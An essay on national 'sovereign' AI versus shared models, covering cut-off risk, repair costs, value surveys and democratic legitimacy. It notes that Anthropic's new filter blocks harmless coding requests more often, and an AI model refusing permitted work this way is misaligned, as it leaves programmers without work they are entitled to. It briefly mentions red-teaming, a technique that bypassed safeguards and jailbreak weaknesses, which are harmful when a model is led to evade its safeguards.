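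After the suspension, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, according to Fortune (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called the suspension a "kill switch" and pointed to a French judge at the International Criminal Court who had lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. It conceded that a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary software was unlikely.

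There are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions from the episode. Both restrictions concerned cybersecurity rather than values, the suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and Americans lost access too. But foreign customers had no warning and no say in the decision, and a government that can cut off a model for security reasons could also do it to gain leverage in a dispute.

A national layer would not have helped. If Estonia had built its school assistant on Fable 5, its additions would have stopped working along with the model. The French council warns that even hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off. OpenAI's programme to supply localised versions of ChatGPT has the same weakness because, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, the company works with the US government to decide where its technology can go.

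The danger of being cut off is therefore an argument for home-grown or downloaded models, which keep running when a foreign supplier withdraws. But countries can't count on a steady supply of good downloadable models, as Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen points out in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He says Europe needs several providers of its own.

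### One model to test, repair and pay for

The same episode also shows that a shared model is easier to repair. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private organisations to attack its safeguards for thousands of hours. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained one new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Users worldwide got the filter when the model returned. With forty national versions, somebody would have had to check the filter against each country's layer.

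Repairing a shared model can also spread a new fault to everyone. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so programmers in Nairobi and Lima have more of their work blocked because of a concern raised in Washington. Supporters of interoperability can answer that one developer can also correct this fault for everyone, and that a country can keep a second model as a backup.

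The best argument for interoperability is probably cost. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute said in a statement published by the Science Media Center and quoted by The Decoder that Europe won't be able to compete with the United States in developing models like Fable 5. He would instead secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. If Europe as a whole can't compete, a country as small as Estonia can't either. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that some European companies also resist the push for local suppliers, warning that isolation leads to inefficiency.

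Small countries could instead pool their resources. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an AI guide for the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, that encourages such coalitions. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment" for AI, a joint European effort like the one that created the aircraft maker. Pooling might reduce dependence on the United States and China. But 108 countries that owned a model together would still have to agree on a shared core or pay for layers of their own.

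There appears to be no sound estimate of what a national version of a leading model costs, or of what divergent rules cost AI developers, so claims that national layers are ruinously expensive or nearly free are guesses. The European Commission's average of €23,000 for adapting a product to another country's rules covers ordinary goods and relies on businesses' own reports. PLURAL's adapters took one chip to train, but that figure excludes legal advice, testing and negotiations with regulators, which may cost far more.

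Another argument for interoperability is moral, that a person's access to facts should not depend on where they live. OpenAI accepts much of this argument, as it promises to keep the substance and balance of facts the same. If students in Seoul and Tokyo both learn who controls Dokdo and who claims it, they share those facts even if they disagree about who should own the islets.

Critics rightly point out that even a selection of facts expresses an outlook. An answer could mention Japan's claim in the first sentence or the last and be accurate either way. But that doesn't justify hiding the claim from Koreans, because readers can't correct for a missing fact the way they can discount an odd emphasis.

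### Whether home-grown models express local values

The case for a home-grown model assumes, on weak evidence, that it will fit the country better than a foreign one. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models that governments and domestic companies had promoted as suited to their own countries. It found that some were significantly less accurate about their home culture than foreign models, and it also found notable weaknesses in their resistance to jailbreaking.

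Russia is a useful test case because its companies have built many models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. One choice usually leaned towards secular values or personal freedom, and the other towards religion or obedience. In most scenarios, the secular or freer choice came second.

The published scores allow a rough comparison between countries. The eight Russian models picked the second option 58% to 73% of the time, and the nine American models 55% to 84%. Both groups averaged 66%. The role a model played mattered much more than its country of origin. Across all twenty models, 80% of choices were secular or freer when the models judged somebody else's behaviour, compared with 57% when they acted on a user's behalf.

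In this comparison, Didenko and colleagues used English prompts and always showed the options in the same order, so a model's tendency to pick the second option could distort its scores. They also had no human baseline. Their results therefore show only that building a model in Russia had not given it a clearly different outlook on these scenarios, not which model is closest to Russian opinion.

Singapore's government-backed SEA-LION models are a more encouraging case, at least for language. Yew and colleagues cite evidence that they handle Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models. But some versions may not be entirely home-grown. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) lists a recent one called Qwen-SEA-LION, whose name suggests it is built on Alibaba's Qwen, so it may also carry Qwen's omissions.

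### A government is not its people

Both sides have mostly treated a country as if it had one opinion. But a government may say it is protecting its people's values when it is protecting itself. Yew and colleagues quote a warning that digital sovereignty can serve "to disguise ambitions to intensify control through digital means". For example, the person who told Semafor about the UAE government's version of ChatGPT described a political line that suited the monarchy and that Emiratis had not voted for.

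Even in a democracy, some communities dispute the state's right to speak for them. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights over data about their people, against the federal government's claims. Companies that sell "sovereign" AI to national governments may never hear from such groups.

Supporters of interoperability have the same problem, since neither a company nor a committee of governments necessarily represents the public. The June order also showed that a company's home government can decide who can use its model anywhere in the world, and people outside the United States can't vote that government out.

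#### Letting each person choose

The Community Alignment survey found that people's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the two value dimensions explained little of the variation between countries. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because they asked about everyday matters such as travel and writing. Questions about abortion or national borders might divide countries more sharply.

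In a hypothetical case, two countries have equal populations. After a death in the family, 60% of people in the first country and 40% in the second want a religious reply from the assistant. Everyone else wants a secular one.

| Arrangement | People who get the reply they want |
|---|---|
| Secular reply for everyone | 50% |
| Each country's majority preference | 60% |
| Each person chooses | 100% |

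National layers help pluralism a little, but individual choice helps far more and also seems technically feasible. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. The models could already write such answers but seldom did by default. Individual settings therefore look like the better option for tone, religion and personal advice.

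#### What individual choice cannot settle

Defenders of national lawmaking can reasonably reply that some answers affect people outside the conversation. If a user asks for a leaflet that defames a neighbour or incites violence against a minority, the user's preferences can't settle whether the model should write it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) that hate speech undermines a public good, the assurance that members of a minority can live as equals. Individual users can't secure that assurance by changing their own settings.

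Democratic lawmaking gives everyone affected a vote, including those who end up on the losing side. They can still protest, challenge the law in court and try to repeal it at the next election. This gives a parliament more right than a company or an individual user to decide which values an AI model must follow.

But the argument from democratic lawmaking works only if people can debate the law. A ban on criticising the president deprives voters of information they need to decide whether to keep the president or the ban. Democratic lawmaking can therefore justify a national layer against incitement, but not one that shields the government from criticism. The Article 19 test draws a similar line, and would also help protect minorities from a majority that wanted to silence them.

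### Alternatives to layering

A company or government that rejects national layers still has to deal with conflicting demands, and each main alternative burdens different people.

| Alternative | Recent example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the strictest rule everywhere | Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 | Users worldwide whose harmless requests it blocks |
| Withdraw the model | Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers who relied on it, and the developer |
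| Let the state block the service | India's order against the chat app Ablo over its map | Users in India and the app's owner |
| Build a home-grown model | The SEA-LION models | Taxpayers, and users if the model is weaker |

A developer facing a demand about values would have much the same options as in these examples, even though the filter and the suspension resulted from a security order and Ablo is not an AI model.

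Applying the strictest rule everywhere is simplest for a developer and may be reasonable for a narrow security risk. For speech, it lets the most restrictive government set the limits for everyone, which is why the FTC warned American companies against it. Withdrawing a model from the country that imposes a restriction at least keeps that restriction from reaching users elsewhere. But Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone because it couldn't tell which users the order covered.

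Blocking a model makes the state responsible for the restriction and lets people see that something is missing, which is an advantage over a layer that quietly changes the answers. But a block also removes everything the state did not object to, such as help with homework or a tax form. Users lose much less with a layer that leaves out one map and tells them so.

A home-grown model gives a country the most control and is the only alternative in the table that also protects against a foreign cut-off. These benefits may justify the expense for a large country or a group of small ones. A small country acting alone would get much of the same protection for far less money by keeping a downloaded model as a backup.

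### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some disputes between the two sides are factual, and researchers could settle or at least narrow them with fairly ordinary studies. They could test whether home-grown models fit local values better by asking people in each country to compare answers from a national and a foreign model without knowing which was which. To learn what national versions cost, they would need developers to publish their spending on legal work, training and testing. Repeating the Community Alignment survey with political questions would show whether countries differ more on borders and religion than on travel advice.

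Other disputes are about who should decide, and surveys cannot settle those. Even if a perfect survey found that 70% of South Koreans wanted an assistant to describe Dokdo as Korean territory and omit Japan's claim, it would not show whether the other 30% have a right to hear about that claim, or whether parliament, the developer or each user should decide.
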